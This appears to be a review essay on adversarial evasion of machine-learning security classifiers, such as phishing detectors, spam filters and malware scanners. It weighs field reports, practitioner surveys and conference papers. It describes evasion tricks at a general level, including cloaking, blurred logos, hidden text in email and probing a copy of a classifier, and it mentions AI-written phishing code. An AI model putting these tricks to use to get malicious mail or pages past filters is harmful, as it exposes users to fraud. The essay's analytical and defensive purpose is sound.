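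Many phishers use cloaking, which means showing their page only to visitors who seem human. Some of the 85 may instead have gone offline before the scanner reached them, since phishing pages are often short-lived. Either way, the result has little to do with how robust Phishpedia's image classifier is. Making the classifier more resistant to altered logos would help with at most 18 of these campaigns.

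When a phishing detector misses a page, researchers can't easily tell whether anyone was trying to evade it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examined phishing pages that each of four detectors had missed. Depending on the detector, 24% to 65% of the missed pages had a logo similar to one on the detector's list. The paper says its findings "could indicate" deliberate manipulation. But one of the detectors, PhishZoo, uses an image-matching method that is poor at finding logos in screenshots, so it would miss some pages even if phishers did nothing to evade it.

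Yuan and colleagues, who reused Apruzzese and colleagues' 100 pages in a 2024 study, give a similar warning. They had no access to the company's detector, so they couldn't confirm that the trick they saw on a page was the reason it got through. Someone with access could replace a blurry logo with a sharp one and see whether the score changed. That would show whether the blur helped the page get through, but not whether the phisher blurred the logo on purpose.

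Draganovic and colleagues examined hundreds of phishing pages from Sigma's uncertain middle range and thought most were poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including people who worked in IT, while most participants easily recognised others. The uncertain range can evidently include pages by both careless and careful phishers.

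### Hidden text in email

Spammers can similarly confuse a filter without putting off the reader by hiding text in an email. They add words or characters to the email's source code and make them invisible or extremely small, so the reader sees only the offer, but the filter may also process the hidden text. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, saw more emails with hidden text in the second half of 2024.

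Hidden text has the advantages of good words and misspellings, but the message still looks normal to a reader. An attacker can make the good words invisible or break up "free" with invisible characters. On the toy filter, breaking up both "free" and "winner" this way works as well as misspelling them, provided the filter doesn't first remove the hidden characters. A cost function that counts only visible damage would give this attack a score of zero.

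Hiding text in emails to evade filters goes back at least to the invisible HTML comments that Fawcett described in 2003. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports widespread use of the method. Senders now hide text in the message body, headers, attachments and the short preview that appears in an inbox. They do this to stop software from recognising a brand name, to mislead it about the language of a message, and to get past keyword filters.

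These purposes suggest that the senders understand how email filters generally work. Hidden text doesn't show that they have tested their messages on a particular classifier, because anyone can add it without feedback from the classifier. Cisco Talos also found that hidden content is far more common in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate mail, so a filter could treat it as evidence against a message. But blocking every email with hidden content would also block some legitimate mail.

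### Who breaks commercial detectors

Researchers rather than criminals carried out many of the best-documented attacks on commercial products, including those that got past Proofpoint's email protection and Gmail's attachment scanner. Miao and colleagues (2023) tested the phishing page detector in Google's browser, which was then showing more than 3.5 million warnings a week. A page has to get past two classifiers, and an evasion technique that researchers had published for an older version still worked on one of them.

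These tests show that attacks on real products are feasible, and sometimes that an outsider has enough access to carry them out, but they can't show that criminals would find such attacks worthwhile. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes this objection to several "real-world" cases, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

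Nasr and colleagues respond to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients by noting that an attacker could instead try random changes to a file and keep the best one at each step. They assume that this attacker would otherwise follow much the same strategy as their gradient-based attack. If so, their test reveals a real weakness even if criminals never use gradients. But they found that the gradient was good at identifying the important changes, so a random search would probably need more attempts. Whether criminals could make that many attempts depends on whether they can test files on their own copy of the classifier or have to send each one through Gmail.

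### AI-written phishing

Since 2022, attackers have also been able to use language models. Reports about AI-assisted attacks often don't distinguish between using AI to search for what a particular classifier misses and using it just to write more messages and code at a lower cost.

Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a phishing campaign that probably used AI-written code. The attackers sent an SVG file, an image format that can contain code, and disguised its harmful part with business terms. Output from Microsoft's own AI system, Security Copilot, described the code as "not something a human would typically write from scratch". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft blocks phishing scam which used AI-generated code to trick users*, the signs of AI writing included long-winded names and generic comments in the code.

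The attackers were clearly trying to avoid detection, but nothing in this account suggests that they tested versions of the file against Microsoft's classifier or used its verdicts to improve them. Microsoft detected and blocked the campaign, partly because of the AI's writing style. This may not be typical, because analysts notice AI-written code when it looks artificial, and code that resembles a person's would probably not appear in such a report.

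In other reports, criminals use AI products as bait. Microsoft (2026) describes imitations of ChatGPT, Claude and other products, including one campaign that sent up to 100,000 emails in a day asking people to update their payment details for ChatGPT. Neither the brand nor the volume shows that anyone optimised the emails against a filter, but a campaign of this size could send enough emails to do so. Lowd and Meek's most thorough search for good words took about 62,000 queries on one filter, fewer than the emails this campaign could send in a day.

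Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a large campaign that used messages about an employer's code of conduct to lead people through several steps and steal their sign-in tokens, which keep a user logged in. Microsoft sees it as part of a trend in which phishers combine persuasion, changing infrastructure and abuse of login systems to keep up with new defences. These attackers adapt to the whole system, so a better text classifier would address only one part of what they do.

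Sending more variants of an email can defeat a filter even if nobody optimises any of them. Suppose each independently written version has a 1% chance of getting past the filter. The chance that at least one of 200 versions gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. If the sender can see which one got through and sends it to everyone else, this trial and error is a black-box attack. If the sender can't see the result, AI has only made the original guessing easier.

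Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious mark in common takes more effort than optimisation. He expected that Sophos could block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Language models could make such a tool easier to build by writing each version afresh, although the SVG campaign shows that they can also leave a recognisable mark.

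### Undetected attacks, intent and falling costs

Effective attacks leave less evidence than ineffective ones. A phisher who trains a private copy of a detector can test thousands of versions of a page on it, and the company that owns the original sees only the final version. The 100 doubtful pages, the altered advertisements and the blocked SVG file all come from attackers who were noticed. Bulk campaigns are also easier to notice than a few carefully written messages to one company, so field reports probably overrepresent unsophisticated attackers.

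Intent is hard to infer even from caught attacks. Suppose phishers copy one another's pages, and some pages happen to have a blurry logo. If detectors block those pages less often, the pages stay online longer and more phishers copy them. Blurry logos then become common among successful phishing pages even though no phisher tried to evade a classifier. To distinguish this from deliberate testing, investigators would need a sequence of earlier versions, or logs of one sender submitting small variations and keeping the ones that pass. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that forensic methods might eventually show whether an attacker used gradients.

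Field evidence also reflects how difficult attacks were at the time. The phishing pages date from July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. A criminal who wanted to attack a copy of a detector then needed to understand machine learning or pay someone who did. If software can now do more of that work, phishers' choices in 2022 are a poor guide to what they will find worthwhile. The older tricks would lose their advantage only if detectors began to catch them, and *TraceScope*'s pages without logos suggest that some still work.

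## Surveys of practitioners and published research

Field reports rarely show how much access an attacker had. The engineers who run a classifier know more, because they decide who can submit inputs and who can see the verdicts. Researchers have surveyed these engineers and tallied the assumptions made in published attacks.

### How much outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI models, conducted between April and July 2023. The researchers recruited participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and did not pay them. The questionnaire was anonymous, and 201 people answered all 43 questions. Participants with several projects chose one to describe.

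In 32.8% of cases, the most common arrangement, outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs but couldn't access the model or its training data. In 25.1% they could access nothing, and another 25.1% of participants skipped at least one of the relevant questions. Grosse and colleagues counted 4.1% of the systems, or about 11, as open to a white-box evasion attack and 34.6% as open to a black-box one. They didn't require the white-box attacker to have the training data. Under NIST's definition, which does, only the 1.8% of systems that gave outsiders full access would qualify.

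Attack papers also assume more queries than many systems allow. Grosse and colleagues compared their answers with 11 black-box evasion attacks from an earlier review:

| Queries | Attacks that need this many | Systems that allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
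| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Most of the attacks fall in a range that few participants reported. But an attacker who needs 500 queries can also attack any system that allows more, so at least 24% of the sample would be exposed. An attack that needs fewer than 100 queries would be possible on 29% to 44%. The mismatch is therefore smaller than a row-by-row comparison suggests, though it does exist. The first row is also uncertain. The lowest answer in the printed questionnaire is "<10", so some of these systems may accept a few queries, and an attacker who has prepared a file on a copy of the classifier needs only one.

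DroidBreaker already uses fewer than 100 queries, as does the attack on phishing detectors by Montaruli and colleagues. Both need a numerical score from the detector, though, and the survey doesn't show how many systems reveal one. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask, but found in a trial run that the question was too specific for people working on so many kinds of AI.

Research and practice show a similar gap on training data. Of 16 papers on poisoning attacks, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of survey participants took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it.

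Only 13.7% of participants, about 37 people, worked in cybersecurity, and spam filters are an unusual case. The question about queries covered the whole time a model is available, and an email provider can hardly limit outsiders to 100 emails over the life of its filter. But senders may never learn how the filter classified their emails, much like the 7.4% of systems in the survey that accept inputs but show no outputs. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on this situation, in which an attacker has to rely on attacks that transfer from another classifier.

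The survey's reported margin of error is about 6 percentage points. That calculation assumes a random sample, but people who volunteer for an unpaid survey because the topic interests them are not one.

### Other surveys since 2020

Earlier studies were mostly about awareness. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* and found that most lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems, detect attacks on them or respond. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) contrasted more than 2,300 research papers from six years with a recent survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they weren't equipped to protect their models. That survey was probably the same 28 interviews, in which case 90% means about 25 organisations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning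 to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reports that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to making models robust.

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) draws on 15 interviews. Thirteen interviewees mentioned ordinary security measures such as passwords and encryption, but only eight mentioned anything that protects the model itself, and many didn't know which of their techniques made an attack harder. One interviewee described "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI" who had probably never heard of the research field. If so, criminals were evading classifiers, though neither they nor their victims would call it adversarial machine learning.

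*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of the subject influenced how they perceived the threat. In the 2024 survey, such knowledge did not correlate significantly with how much access respondents' systems gave to outsiders. Training may therefore change what engineers worry about without reducing outsiders' access to their systems.

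The newest surveys are very small. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, but the problems people described included private data and devices that someone could reverse-engineer, so five is not a count of evasion attacks. Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But they made six such comparisons among 12 people, and neither of the two results for security would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

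*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) reports a survey about concern over adversarial AI, mainly at financial institutions and consulting firms. It received 14 complete responses, so one person changes the result by about seven percentage points. The World Economic Forum asked a broader question in 2025, and 37% of organisations in its report had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). A company with such a process may still never check whether anyone evades its spam filter.

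### What the papers measure

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them, and two team members read each one independently. Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, and 63% used images. About 80% tested a model without the other parts of a working system. Some attacked real products, but in none of these products were the verdicts hidden from users, as they are in Facebook's spam defence.

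Apruzzese and colleagues point out that only three of the 88 papers gave the cost of an attack in money. One gave the price of the projectors used to fool an object detector, and two calculated that the queries needed to copy a commercial model would cost a few dollars. None of the papers measured human effort. About half released their code, with the share rising from 25% in 2019 to 65% in 2021.

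These criticisms apply less to malware research. Apruzzese and colleagues say that 5% of the papers deal with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, but in their own list the five papers on malware and two on phishing alone make up 8%. Ten papers tested at least one classifier that wasn't a neural network, including all five on malware. Six of the seven papers on malware and phishing released code. Seven papers are a small sample, however, and many attacks on spam filters and malware detectors appeared at other conferences or in journals.

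The labels for attackers also mean different things in different papers. An attacker who knows everything except the training data is called white-box in one paper, and nearly the same attacker is called gray-box in another. Anyone who compares papers with survey answers has to look up what each attacker can access.

Later reviews cover different sets of papers, so they don't show whether researchers now measure cost more often. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) analysed 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. That is about 72 a year, compared with 29 in the earlier count, but its count includes papers on AI safety as well as security. *SoK* (2025) examined 183 defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. It criticised the field for weak threat models, toy datasets and a lack of tests against attackers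 who adapt.

The review closest to spam and malware is *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025). It covers generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Of 231 studies that used them for cyber defence, 16 (6.9%) released code, a far smaller share than at the leading conferences. About a quarter of the 231 offered evidence relevant to deployment, but none showed that a defence kept working in long-term operation. The review also found 150 pairs of results that seemed comparable because they were reported for the same dataset and measure, but in no pair had both studies split and prepared the data in the same way.

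*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) blames peer review for part of the mismatch. It argues that reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect but rarely ask how an attacker would get the access that an attack requires. Its example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. One version assumes that the attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows about 25,000 record accesses, or 30% of a week's total. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of only about 140 that week.

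### Rare attacks or unnoticed ones

Practitioners' low concern has two plausible explanations. Attacks like those in research papers may be rare, in which case it makes sense for firms to spend their money elsewhere. Or firms may be missing the attacks because they don't look for them.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* takes the first view and advises most companies against robust models. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the classifier robust. The paper assumes that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the robust one is as accurate on attacks as on everything else. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the robust classifier is worth having when

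z < pA.

If a detector is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, making it robust is worthwhile as long as its accuracy falls by no more than 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit drops to about 0.01 points. But if a successful attack also does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the limit returns to about 0.94 points. The advice therefore depends on how frequent and how harmful attacks are, and none of these surveys measured the share of inputs that are attacks. That share also changes, because criminals tend to repeat an attack that works.

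Grosse and colleagues' 2024 results give the first explanation some support, since outsiders can't easily attack a system they can't reach. But it doesn't explain much about spam filters, because anyone can send them email. The second explanation also has support, because most of the 28 organisations interviewed in 2020 lacked the means to detect an attack. The 2024 survey asked participants to rate how likely they would be to notice one, from 1 to 100. The answers averaged 50 and varied so much that Grosse and colleagues left them out of their analysis.

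More participants wouldn't solve this problem. The share of firms that report an attack is roughly

share attacked × chance that an attacked firm notices.

If 5% of firms report an attack, the share actually attacked could be 5%, if all of them noticed, or 50%, if only one in ten did. Questions about access avoid this problem, but they measure only how many systems somebody could attack, as far as the engineers know. Eykholt and colleagues explain that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its model's outputs into the headers of the emails it scanned, which allowed researchers to train a copy of the model. If a survey had asked Proofpoint's engineers beforehand whether outsiders could see those outputs, they might well have said no.

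A company could separate the two explanations by having analysts inspect a random sample of the emails its filter had passed, whatever their scores. If they found no deliberate evasion in 10,000 emails, the true share of evasive emails would probably be below 0.03%. A service that delivers 10 million emails a day could still be delivering up to 3,000 evasive ones daily.

Companies could also search their logs for people probing the classifier, because query-based attacks tend to submit many similar inputs in a row. Eykholt and colleagues tested a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50. Against a hardened image classifier, a black-box attack succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor and in 13 with it. But attackers who put enough ordinary queries between their attempts escaped detection almost every time.

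A log that shows no attacks is informative only if the company knows how often its monitoring catches attacks. The company could measure this by planting attacks of its own. If the monitoring caught 40 of 50 planted attacks and also caught four real ones, there were probably about five real attacks. If it caught only two of the 50, the same four would suggest about 100. Both estimates hold only for attacks about as easy to notice as the planted ones.
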